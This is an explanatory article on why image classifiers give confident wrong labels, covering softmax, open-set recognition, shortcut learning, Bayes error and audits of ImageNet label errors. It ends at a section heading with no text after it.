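# Why image classifiers confidently mislabel look-alikes, and how often they are wrong

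## How an image classifier arrives at a label and a confidence score

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one or more labels for what it shows, chosen from a list called the label set. A bird-identification program's label set, for instance, may contain a few hundred species names and nothing else. The classifier usually also gives a confidence, a number between 0 and 1. Researchers mostly judge classifiers by top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the first answer counts as correct, and mostly on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) measured a top-1 accuracy of 91.3% on ImageNet for EVA-02, one of the strongest models.

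Some of the remaining errors are on clear, ordinary photographs. A classifier may mistake a toy for the real thing, or one snake species for another, with a confidence close to 1. The easiest way to see how this can happen is to follow one photograph, here of a person in a bear costume.

### From pixels to "brown bear"

EVA-02 is a supervised classifier, which means it learned from images that people had labelled from a fixed set of labels. Such a program resizes the photograph, often to 224 by 224 pixels, and reads it as about 150,000 numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. A neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable weights, turns these numbers, layer by layer, into new ones called features. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps so that each picture's official label gets a higher score. The network learns its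 features through these adjustments, without anyone specifying them by hand. Early layers typically respond to edges and textures, and later ones to something more like fur or a snout.

The last layer uses the image's features to compute one score per label. It has a separate set of weights for each label, multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the products. The influential network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* has 60 million adjustable parameters and a thousand outputs in its last layer.

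Suppose the costume photograph gets a score of 6 for "brown bear", 2 for "teddy bear" and 1 for "gorilla". The scores are invented, but all three labels are real ImageNet categories; the other 997 can wait. Raw scores make poor probabilities, since, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, they may be negative and need not add up to 1. A formula called softmax removes both defects. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

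confidence in a label = e^(score of that label) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all labels on the list

| Label | Score | e^score | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| brown bear | 6 | 403.4 | 0.976 |
| teddy bear | 2 | 7.4 | 0.018 |
| gorilla | 1 | 2.7 | 0.007 |

Rounded to two decimals, the shares are 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01. These add up to 1.01 because of rounding. The exact shares always add up to 1, and *Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning* (2023) gives a one-line proof. The program outputs the label "brown bear" with a confidence of 0.98.

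ImageNet has labels for ballplayers, grooms, fur coats and ski masks, but none for a person in a costume, so the classifier could not have given the right answer whatever scores it assigned. The costumed person is an out-of-vocabulary object, meaning one whose true category is missing from the label set. The 0.98 measures only how far "brown bear" scored above the other labels.

The confidence score depends on more than the picture. Softmax uses only the gaps between scores, so subtracting 10 from all three changes them to −4, −8 and −9 but leaves the confidence at 0.98. If low scores for every label were a sign that none of them fits, the confidence would not reflect it. The ratio between two labels' probabilities grows exponentially with the gap between their scores. A lead of 4 points makes "brown bear" about 55 times as likely as "teddy bear", and doubling all three scores raises the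 confidence to 0.9996. Confidence also depends on the number of labels. If each of the 997 missing labels had a score of −3, together they would take up about a tenth of the total, leaving "brown bear" with 0.87.

The label is "brown bear" in all of these variations because softmax converts the scores into confidences without changing their order, so the highest score always determines the label. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers with a confidence of 0.98 are right 98 times in 100. This can only be checked by counting right and wrong answers.

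### Matching a picture with captions

A supervised classifier's list of labels is fixed once training ends. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model that removes this restriction by matching images with written descriptions. CLIP consists of two networks trained together on 400 million images and the texts that accompanied them on the internet. One network turns an image into a string of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for a text. Training raises the similarity between the embeddings of an image and its own text, and lowers it for mismatched pairs.

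To classify images with CLIP, the user writes a list of labels. Each label goes into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", and the program computes the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and each caption's, which is higher the more closely the two embeddings point in the same direction. Radford and colleagues found that this template alone raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over bare category names, which can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has one "crane" category for the bird and another for the machine.

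According to *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), CLIP's score for a label is 100 times the cosine similarity, and softmax converts the scores into confidences as before. If the costume photograph has similarities of 0.27, 0.23 and 0.22 with the captions for brown bear, teddy bear and gorilla, the scores are 27, 23 and 22. The gaps between these scores are the same as in the table, so the confidences are too, and a similarity lead of 0.04 is enough for near-certainty.

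The user can add labels to the list without retraining the model, but someone has to think of the costume first. If the user adds "a photo of a person in a bear costume" and its similarity to the image is 0.29, that label gets a confidence score of 0.88 and the score for "brown bear" drops to 0.12.

SigLIP, a later image-text model from Google DeepMind, learned to judge each image-caption pair separately as a match or a non-match (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, 2023). It converts each pair's score to a probability with the sigmoid formula, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)), which involves no other caption, so every caption can come out as a poor match. For example, scores of −6, −10 and −11 give match probabilities of 0.0025, 0.00005 and 0.00002. In principle, SigLIP can therefore indicate that none of the captions fit. But people who classify with SigLIP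 typically apply a softmax over the candidate labels, as *BiCLIP* (2026) describes, and softmax turns the same three scores into 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01.

### Answering in free text

A multimodal language model takes a picture and a question and writes its answer one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Given the costume photograph, it can write "a person in a bear costume". To use the model on a benchmark, somebody still has to match that answer to one of the benchmark's labels.

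*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual ways of getting a label from such a model. In the open-world set-up, the model names what it sees, and a separate text encoder finds the category name with the closest meaning. In the closed-world set-up, the prompt lists all 1,000 names and tells the model to pick one. Models still sometimes answer with a name that is not on the list. Earlier evaluations counted these answers as wrong, while Kisel and colleagues also tried replacing them with the nearest listed name. In the multiple-choice set-up, the model chooses from only four options, one of which is correct.

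The measured accuracy of a multimodal language model depends heavily on the test procedure. On 31,250 ImageNet images with their original labels, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 70.9% in the open-world set-up, 75.4% when given the full list of class names, and 76.4% when answers outside the list were also matched to the nearest name. Giving the list to LLaVA-OneVision, an open-source model, lowered its accuracy from 62.0% to 43.4%. Multiple-choice tests inflate accuracy most when the wrong options are random. Using wrong options that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the right one lowers accuracy by 10–15%.

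In open-world scoring, the model may describe the costume photograph accurately, but the text encoder may then select "brown bear" or "teddy bear" as the closest of the 1,000 names. The benchmark would count a correct description as an error. If the prompt includes the full list, the model, like a supervised classifier, has no correct label to choose.

Confidence is less well defined here than for the other models. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) covers two possible measures. The first is the probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, which comes from a softmax over its whole vocabulary. For free text, this depends on phrasing as well as recognition, because answers such as "a bear costume" and "someone dressed as a bear" split the probability between them. The second is a number the model writes when prompted for one. The paper's multiple-choice prompt requests a whole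 number from 0 ("very unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain") for each of the four options. The model generates these numbers as text, so no formula makes them add up to 100.

### ImageNet and its labels

ImageNet is a database that by August 2014 held 14.2 million images, filed under 21,841 concepts from WordNet, a lexical database of English. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that people usually use the name for something smaller, the 2012 benchmark from the database's yearly competition. That benchmark has 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per category) and 100,000 test images.

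*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers collected the labels by starting from a category and searching for pictures of it. For "whippet", they queried several image search engines with that word, "whippet dog", "whippet greyhound", and translations into languages such as Chinese and Spanish. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw the candidate pictures with a definition of the category and a Wikipedia link, and marked whether each picture contained an example of it. Several workers voted on each picture, with more votes for a hard category such as Burmese cat than for cats in general. The organisers later checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors.

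The 0.3% error rate is less impressive than it sounds because the workers saw only one proposed label and no alternatives, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) notes. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a picture of a feather boa that passed as "quill", which looks plausible until one learns that "feather boa" is also on the list. Each image also got exactly one label, even if it showed several objects. Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 validation images under the name ReImageNet and put the share of wrong original labels at about 12%.

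The organisers knew that an image with the single label "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and that a program could not determine which of the two to name. They therefore allowed five guesses per image and reported top-5 error, the share of images for which none of the five matched the label.

Top-5 error fell sharply in 2012, when a University of Toronto team entered a deep neural network, now known as AlexNet, and got 16.4%. The runner-up, which used older methods, had 26.2%. The next year 24 teams entered, more than in the previous three years combined, and most of them used deep networks. By 2014 the best error was 6.7%. The categories and test images had stayed the same since 2012, so the results could be compared from year to year. More importantly, Beyer and colleagues point out that techniques that improved ImageNet scores usually worked on other tasks too. ImageNet became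 the field's standard benchmark, and Volkov and colleagues still call top-1 accuracy on it the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition.

In the researchers' own measurements on the original labels, EVA-02 scored 91.3%, the largest SigLIP 2 model 86.7% and GPT-5.4 72.5%. EVA-02 trained on ImageNet's categories and labels, and the gap narrows when corrected labels replace the originals, so these scores do not show that GPT-5.4 is the weakest of the three at recognising things in general.

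### The pictures that cause trouble

The person in the bear costume is a look-alike, something that resembles members of a category without belonging to it. A depiction is a look-alike made to represent the object, such as a toy gun. ImageNet has no consistent policy on depictions. For example, it has a label for a toy bear, "teddy", but none for a toy elephant. The annotators of ReImageNet had to ask whether a toy gun is a toy or a gun, and added a tag, "rendition", for objects that appear as a toy, a drawing or another imitation. A program that answers "revolver" for a toy revolver can then count as correct, so the error rate on depictions depends partly on how annotators chose to label them.

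Other look-alikes are real members of a neighbouring category. Fine-grained categories differ only in small visual details, and ImageNet has many of them, including 120 breeds of dog. It also has categories for the Saharan horned viper and the North American sidewinder, two snakes that look nearly identical to non-experts. Volkov and colleagues corrected one "horned viper" label to "sidewinder" only after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

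ImageNet itself contains out-of-vocabulary objects. Volkov and colleagues report that 1,886 of the validation images (3.8%) contain nothing from the 1,000 categories, so their official labels cannot be right. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), which builds a test set out of such images, gives ReImageNet's count as 2,597. The annotators were still verifying their work, which may explain the difference.

An image can also be hard to classify because of distribution shift, a systematic difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is given later. For example, the test set ObjectNet shows objects in deliberately varied real-life settings. Its categories overlap with ImageNet's, but its photographs look different from the web images collected for ImageNet through search queries.

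The images in all these cases are natural, meaning that nobody has altered their pixels to fool a classifier. Brittleness here means that the model fails on such images. In an engineered image, an attacker has computed changes to the pixels, often too small to notice, to force a wrong answer. The success of these attacks is weak evidence of how often classifiers mislabel ordinary photographs.

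## Theory: why a classifier can be wrong and certain

Theorists have offered several explanations for confident mistakes. Four are worth distinguishing because they start from different premises, and some fit the case of the person in the bear costume much better than others.

### No label for "none of these"

The costume photograph's 0.98 came from comparing the listed labels only with one another. If the label set is fixed and lacks the object's true category, every possible answer is wrong, but how confident the wrong answer is still depends on the scores. If one label leads each of the other K − 1 labels by the same gap g, then

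confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + (K − 1) × e^(−g))

With 1,000 labels, a lead of 6.9 over the other scores gives a confidence of 0.50, and a lead of 11.5 gives 0.99. With no lead, every label gets 0.001. A classifier could therefore signal that nothing on the list fits, but only if all thousand scores were nearly equal. A furry shape with a snout won't produce such even scores, because it shares too many features with bears.

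A classifier that must choose from a fixed list of labels will mislabel any object not on the list, but not necessarily with high confidence. In practice, confidence does drop on such objects, though not by much. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny colour pictures in ten categories such as cats and trucks. Its average confidence was 0.95 on new pictures from those categories and between 0.74 and 0.80 on pictures of house numbers, classrooms and other things outside them. A confidence threshold low enough to keep 95% of the pictures from the ten categories also let through 67% to 78% of the others.

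Researchers call the task of handling such inputs open-set recognition. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with the usual closed-set test, in which every category also appeared in training. The paper defines a quantity called open-space risk, which a good open-set classifier should keep low. Each image is a point in a space whose axes are the features, and open space is the part far from any training image. *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) explains open-space risk as the share of the labelled region that lies in open space.

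A classifier might use a single feature, furriness, scored from 0 to 100, with all the bears in its training set between 60 and 70. If it labels everything above 50 "bear", 40 of those 50 units contain no training images, so its open-space risk is 0.8. Labelling only 55 to 75 lowers the risk to 0.5. Labelling only 60 to 70 lowers it to zero, but the classifier then rejects a real bear at 72. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimise a weighted sum of open-space risk and ordinary training error.

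Their classifier, the 1-vs-Set machine, adds a second boundary parallel to the first, much like the upper limit at 75. But with more than one feature, the slab between the two boundaries still extends to infinity, as *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) points out. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) introduced OpenMax for neural networks. OpenMax adds a layer that uses the activations just before the last layer to estimate the probability of an unknown category, and it provably bounds the open-space risk.

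A bound on open-space risk doesn't limit the number of mislabeled photographs, because the risk measures volume in feature space, and even a small volume can contain many photographs. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) adds that the risk is hard to quantify because the unknown categories are absent from training. Look-alikes pose a more basic problem, since a good costume may have a furriness of 65, in the middle of the real bears, where no limit on open space excludes it. In *Learning and the Unknown*, Boult and colleagues (2019) argue that unknown inputs need not produce uncertain answers, so neither rejecting uncertain answers nor adding a "none of these" category to the training set is enough. They judged the open-set methods of the time, the field to which OpenMax belongs, insufficient for deep networks.

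### Confidence far from the training images

Hein and colleagues also proved a theorem about inputs unlike anything in the training set. It covers networks built from ReLUs (units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero) along with standard convolutional, residual and pooling layers. For almost any input, as all the pixel values are multiplied by a larger and larger factor, the network's confidence in some label tends to 1. The only condition is that the network must not weight the input identically for two different labels. Hein and colleagues consider such identical weighting hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

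The proof relies on such a network being piecewise linear. As long as no ReLU switches between passing and blocking, each label's score follows a single linear formula. The switching points divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own formulas. As α increases, αx moves outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot re-enter one it has left, and because there are only finitely many, it must eventually enter a region it never leaves. From there on, each label's score changes at a constant rate. The gap between the label with the highest rate and every other label grows without limit, so softmax gives that label a confidence approaching 1.

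With two labels and a gap of 0.5 × α, the confidence is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.5α)):

| Scale α | Score gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 |

The input is no clearer in the last row than in the first. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all scores by a constant, only delays the rise in confidence. With a constant of 2, confidence reaches 0.993 at a scale of 20 instead of 10.

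Pixel values have a maximum, usually coded as 1, so a pixel at 0.5 can at most double. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. They tested how much this matters by scaling up random noise until the confidence reached 99.9%. Their CIFAR-10 network typically needed a factor of 8.1, which pushes many pixels out of the valid range. But after they forced the pixels back into range, 99.9% of the noise images still got a confidence above 95%.

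That answers the objection for noise, but people do not photograph noise. A picture of a toy or a costume resembles the training images and is likely to lie close to them, so the theorem has little relevance to it. The theorem also does not cover many current classifiers. EVA-02, for example, is a transformer, a type of network whose attention layers multiply activations with one another, so its scores are not piecewise linear.

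The fixes that Hein and colleagues tried show the same gap between noise and look-alikes. One adds noise images to the training set and penalises any confidence on them above an even split between the classes. A stricter version searches near each noise image for the variant with the highest confidence, and penalises that. The table gives the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence under each kind of training.

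| Test images | Ordinary training | With noise | With worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed categories | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 other categories) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet photographs of other categories | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The stricter method lowered confidence on noise to 0.10, the lowest possible with ten labels, without raising the error rate on listed categories. However, it made almost no difference on ordinary photographs of unlisted things. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce when new images have a structure similar to the training images, as look-alikes do.

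A more thorough solution would change how the network computes its scores. In a radial basis function network, each training example affects the scores only for inputs near it. For an input far from all the training examples, every score approaches zero, and the confidence provably approaches an even split among the classes. In 2018 Hein and colleagues called obtaining a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks a very important open problem.

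### Features that are good enough for training

A network can also confuse a look-alike with the real thing because its training did not require it to use the features that tell them apart. The usual training penalty, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the network's confidence in the official label. Suppose one network recognises bears by their fur alone, and another also uses body proportions. If both give every bear in the training set a confidence of 0.98, both receive a penalty of about 0.02 per picture. Without costumes in the training set, nothing favours the second network, and the first will label a realistic costume "brown bear" as confidently as it would a real bear.

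According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), Geirhos and colleagues coined the term "shortcut learning" in 2020 for this reliance on surface regularities in place of the intended task. Networks stop at the shortcut partly because the training signal weakens as confidence grows. Cross-entropy pushes up the correct label's score in proportion to 1 minus the confidence. Once fur has raised the confidence from 0.5 to 0.98, the push has fallen from 0.5 to 0.02, a 25-fold drop, and the network learns little from other features. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reviews theoretical work on a related effect called gradient starvation, in which a network responds less to one feature the stronger another is. It also cites a proof that networks are biased toward simple decision boundaries over complex ones, and reports that this happens even when the simple feature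 predicts the label less well.

Which feature a network relies on first is partly predictable. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) tested networks on data where several cues predicted the label equally well, and found that they chose cues in a fairly regular order, with colour ahead of orientation, for example. On photographs of faces, ethnicity was an easier cue to use than age. The paper attributes the order to the fact that far more settings of a network's weights correspond to simple cues than to complicated ones.

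Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call a network excessively invariant if its output stays the same while the object in the picture changes into something else. They explain this in terms of information. Suppose half the training pictures show bears and half show parrots, so the label carries one bit of information. If fur alone predicts the label perfectly, it supplies the whole bit. Body shape could also supply that bit on its own, but it adds nothing once the network uses fur. Cross-entropy training increases only the information that the network's scores carry about the training labels, so it does not push the network to use body shape as well.

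Jacobsen and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier that can also run backwards, from output to image, to see how much a trained network ignores. Its top-1 error of 29.5% was comparable to standard networks of the time. They combined the thousand label scores of one picture with everything the classifier had ignored in another, and ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second picture but had exactly the same scores as the first. This shows that the scores retain only a small part of what a person sees. Because the images were engineered, the experiment doesn't measure how often a natural look-alike has the same scores as the object it resembles.

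The same paper's remedy is to train a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored part, while training the main network to prevent it from succeeding. All the information about the label then has to go into the scores. In the parrot example, this would make the scores depend on body shape, which might expose the costume. It could not make them depend on the zip, because neither bears nor parrots have one, so a zip carries no information about the training labels.

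More training data can also move a network off a shortcut, under conditions that Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, try to specify. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the data:

total cost = bits to describe the classifier + number of pictures × wasted bits per picture

A classifier wastes bits when its probabilities differ from the true ones. Suppose that a fur detector takes 1,000 bits to describe and wastes 0.10 bits per picture because of occasional costumes and fur coats, while a detector of whole animals takes 5,000 bits and wastes 0.02 per picture. The total of description and waste is the same for both at 50,000 pictures, and the fur detector's total is lower for any smaller number. If look-alikes are so rare in the training set that the fur detector wastes only 0.021 bits per picture, the totals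 are equal at 4 million pictures, about three times the size of ImageNet's training set. With no look-alikes at all, the two detectors may waste the same amount, and then the whole-animal detector, though better, has the higher total however large the training set is.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks. The theory predicted how much data networks would need before they switched features, and across the configurations tested, these predictions had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed amounts. More data did not always help, because when the watermarks predicted the label better than the digit's shape did, networks with enough data stopped using the shape and memorised the watermarks. The theory treats features as separate alternatives, but the researchers concede that real tasks involve many partly useful features that a network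 may blend.

None of this proves that a particular network ignores a particular feature. ImageNet has a label for toy bears but not for toy elephants, so training on it rewards features that separate toy bears from live ones but not features that do the same for elephants. Experiments are needed to show whether networks rely on texture or background.

### Pictures that fit two labels

Some errors would remain even if a classifier used every feature in the picture. Suppose 10% of images fit two labels with odds of 60 to 40. The best strategy is to always choose the more likely label, which is wrong for 40% of those images. No classifier that uses only the image can then have an error rate below 0.10 × 0.40 = 4%. Statisticians call this minimum the Bayes error. For two labels, it is the average, over all images, of the less likely label's probability.

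The error floor depends on the information available and on the scoring rule. Knowing where the photo was taken was enough to identify the viper as a sidewinder, which the pixels alone might not have been. If an image shows both a strawberry and an apple, odds of 60 to 40 may only reflect which one annotators tend to name, and the error disappears once the benchmark accepts either label. Ambiguity also does not explain certainty, because a calibrated classifier would have a confidence of only 0.6 on an image with those odds.

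Nobody can observe the true odds for a photograph, but researchers can ask many people to label it and count the votes. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) estimates the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve, by averaging the minority's share of the vote. If three images get votes of 50–0, 45–5 and 30–20, the minority shares are 0, 0.1 and 0.4, and the estimated Bayes error is 16.7%. The calculation doesn't require a model or the images.

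Fashion-MNIST is a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. After its ten categories were merged into two, the lowest possible error rate was estimated at 3.48%. A standard network, ResNet-18, had an error rate of 3.85% against labels drawn from the same votes, so by this estimate about nine tenths of its errors were unavoidable.

On CIFAR-10, a stronger network, a Vision Transformer, made fewer errors than the estimated minimum in all four of the two-label tasks that Ishida and colleagues tried. They attribute this mainly to the labels. CIFAR-10's creators found the pictures by searching for category names and then shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, but the voters saw only the shrunken versions, so their votes measure the ambiguity of a harder task. When tested against labels drawn from those votes, the same network had an error rate level with the estimated minimum or slightly above it.

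Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) corrected for this mismatch in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*. They sorted the images by vote share and used the original labels to convert the shares into probabilities, never giving a higher share a lower probability. They proved that the resulting estimate converges to the true minimum error if the votes rank the images in the right order. For CIFAR-10, the corrected estimates were far lower than the uncorrected one.

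A limited number of votes also causes a smaller error in the opposite direction, tending to make the floor look too low. With about 50 votes per image, Ushio and colleagues put this effect at no more than 0.28 percentage points for separating CIFAR-10's animals from its vehicles, whereas the earlier bound allowed 56 points. Even 0.28 points is more than five times the Vision Transformer's 0.05% error rate on that task, so we cannot tell from raw votes whether such a model can still improve. The method also works only for two labels, and they leave tasks with more labels, such as ImageNet's thousand, to future work.

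Votes can also show whether classifiers are uncertain about the images that divide people. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared eight networks with the CIFAR-10 voters. On 50.4% of the images, all eight networks gave the same label while the voters disagreed. The networks were unanimous on 83.5% of the images, and the voters on only 35.7%.

These figures overstate the problem. With 51 voters per image, one careless click breaks unanimity. If each voter independently made a mistake 2% of the time, only 36% of images would get a unanimous vote, even if none were ambiguous. Carelessness doesn't explain all the disagreement, since the second choices tend to be sensible, such as "horse" for a deer. But on an ambiguous image, eight ideal classifiers would also agree, because each would choose the more likely label.

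Singh and Pakrashi found correlations of only 0.24 to 0.55 between a network's uncertainty and human disagreement across CIFAR-10 and a set of facial expressions. Some of that mismatch may be legitimate, because a network may be able to extract more information from a 32-by-32-pixel image than a person can. The rest would be confidence that the image does not justify.

### How often such pictures occur

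Each of the four arguments gives an error rate only when combined with a count of the images that meet its premises. The 4% floor, for instance, followed from an assumption that 10% of images were ambiguous. Such counts exist for ImageNet. In the 625 categories that Kisel and colleagues re-annotated, about 5% of the images show nothing on ImageNet's list of categories, and roughly 40% should have more than one label. A classifier that must always answer is therefore wrong on at least one in twenty of these images, though the count doesn't measure how many of those answers are highly confident. ImageNet's organisers also collected photographs by category name, which favours objects that are on the list. People with phones photograph whatever is in front of them, so the share of unlisted objects in their pictures may be quite different.

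## Audits of benchmark mistakes: how many are real

A benchmark marks an answer wrong whenever it differs from the official label, so either the model or the label may be wrong. To find out which, researchers audit the benchmark by having people check the pictures again. Some audits cover only the answers marked wrong, which takes little work if the model is accurate. These audits can only raise a model's score. Other audits relabel every picture and score the models again, which can also lower a score because a model loses credit wherever its answer matched a wrong label.

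### The first audits

In 2020, Beyer and colleagues had six models suggest labels for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. When all six agreed with the official label, as they did for about half the images, the researchers kept it without further checks. For each of the other images, five crowd workers saw up to eight suggested labels and answered yes, no or maybe to each. The resulting label set, ReaL, covers 46,837 images and excludes the 3,163 that ended up with no label.

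"Are We Done with ImageNet?" scored ImageNet's official labels against ReaL, its reassessed labels, as if a model had produced them. The official labels got 90.0%, while the two best classifiers of the time got about 90.5%.

Part of the classifiers' success on the official labels came from predicting the annotators' habits rather than from recognising objects. A picture of a desktop computer usually also shows a monitor and a keyboard, which are ImageNet categories too. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model choosing at random among the correct labels would match the official label "desktop computer" on 29.9% of such pictures. Two strong classifiers matched it on 71.1%, because they had learned from the training set which of several objects annotators tend to label.

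For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), three of the researchers spent three months checking the 182,597 distinct answers that 72 models had given on about 40,000 pictures, half from ImageNet and half from a newer test set. They found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the ImageNet pictures. Accepting any correct label raised the typical model's accuracy by 8.9 percentage points.

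A year later, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for wrong labels with an algorithm that flags a picture if a model rates some other label as much more likely than the official one. The algorithm flagged 5,440 ImageNet pictures, and crowd workers confirmed 2,916 of these as label errors, or 5.8% of the validation set. The confirmed errors include 597 pictures in which most workers saw both the official object and the suggested one, so the official label was incomplete rather than wrong. However, the algorithm would not flag a wrong label that the model also predicted.

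Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on the pictures for which crowd workers had agreed on a different label. The models that scored best on the original, wrong labels scored worst on the corrected ones. Larger networks had learned more of the systematic labelling mistakes than small ones.

### Every remaining mistake of one strong model

By 2022, the best models made so few mistakes under multilabel scoring that people could check all of them. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) did this in *When does dough become a bagel?* for ViT-3B, a supervised classifier with 3 billion parameters. Its accuracy was 89.5% on the official labels and 96.3% on the 20,000 images for which Shankar and colleagues had tried to collect every correct label, which left 676 apparent mistakes.

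Five of the researchers formed a panel, voted on the mistakes and discussed every picture on which they disagreed. Some cases required outside research. In one, the model had labelled a car "taxi", though it had no taxi markings apart from its yellow colour. The panel recognised a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis and found the same type of car with the same style of licence plate, so they accepted the label.

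For 221 of the 676 pictures, ViT-3B had given an answer that no earlier model had given, so nobody had judged it before. The panel accepted the model's answer or found the label faulty in 140 of these cases. After checking the other pictures too, the panel had dismissed 298 apparent mistakes in total (44%) because the answer was correct or defensible or the label was faulty. This raised the model's accuracy to 97.9%. The panel sorted the remaining 378 mistakes into four categories.

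| Kind of mistake | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained confusion of two listed categories | 242 | 64.0% | a wall clock labelled "sundial" |
| Fine-grained confusion with an out-of-vocabulary object | 54 | 14.3% | a chinchilla labelled "hamster" |
| Spurious cue | 52 | 13.8% | a desk with a monitor and mouse, but no computer in view, labelled "desktop computer" |
| Untypical example of its category | 30 | 7.9% | an unusual stove labelled "hamper" |

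They also rated how bad each mistake was. A "major" mistake is one that a person who understands the categories would find obviously wrong, such as labelling dough "jigsaw puzzle". Mistaking a kuvasz for a Great Pyrenees, another large white dog, is minor. About 40% of the mistakes (155) were major, which means a strong 2022 classifier was obviously wrong on about 0.8% of the 20,000 images. The official labels had put its error rate above 10%.

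The mistakes were spread across many pairs of categories, most of which were confused only once or twice. The two most frequent confusions, American chameleon with green lizard and Madagascar cat with indri (two kinds of lemur), occurred five times each. Adding training pictures for a few categories would therefore fix few of the mistakes.

The training set explained some of the stranger answers. ViT-3B labelled one picture "dishwasher" although it showed none, and eight of the ten most similar training pictures showed piles of dishes with no dishwasher in view. Vasudevan and colleagues also found that 797 validation images have exact copies in the training set, each with a different label. ImageNet's organisers had apparently removed duplicates within each category but not between categories. Of the copies' labels that the researchers could check, about two thirds were also correct, so many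 of these pictures fit two labels.

The panel repeated the review with a more accurate model, Greedy Soups, and confirmed 249 mistakes, 36% of them major. The mix of categories was similar, though many of the pictures were different. Greedy Soups corrected 209 of ViT-3B's mistakes but made 170 new ones on pictures ViT-3B had got right. It also gave 198 answers that nobody had judged before, and 46% of these were correct or involved a faulty label. A new model's score on an old list of accepted labels is therefore too low until someone checks its new answers.

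To test future models, Vasudevan and colleagues assembled ImageNet-M, a set of 68 pictures on which at least three of four strong models had made a major mistake. ViT-3B got none of them right, Greedy Soups got 19, and the best of the four got 24. Among models that weren't used to select the pictures, most of the older ones, going back to AlexNet, got between 10 and 25, and the best recent one, a version of CoCa trained further on ImageNet, got 42. AlexNet did better than ViT-3B only because the researchers had picked pictures that ViT-3B got wrong. CoCa also benefited from the way the pictures were selected, though probably not enough to explain all 42.

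Because a panel can't review hundreds of models, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program that sorts mistakes into similar categories, and ran it on 962 models. The program counts a mistake as fine-grained, for instance, if the model's answer and an accepted label belong to the same group, out of 161 groups of similar classes. If several explanations fit, the program assigns the mildest. Mistakes that fit none count as severe.

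More accurate models made fewer mistakes, and a smaller share of those mistakes were severe. For man-made objects, that share fell about three times as fast once multilabel accuracy had passed 93%. Fine-grained confusions made up as much as 88% of a model's mistakes on animals and other organisms, but at most 50% on man-made objects, where spurious cues and out-of-vocabulary objects mattered more. The program found no explanation for 62 of ViT-3B's 378 mistakes and agreed with the panel on 73% of the others. Its bias toward mild explanations makes all the models look somewhat better, but that alone would not make the share of severe mistakes fall as accuracy rises.

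### Relabelling all 50,000 pictures

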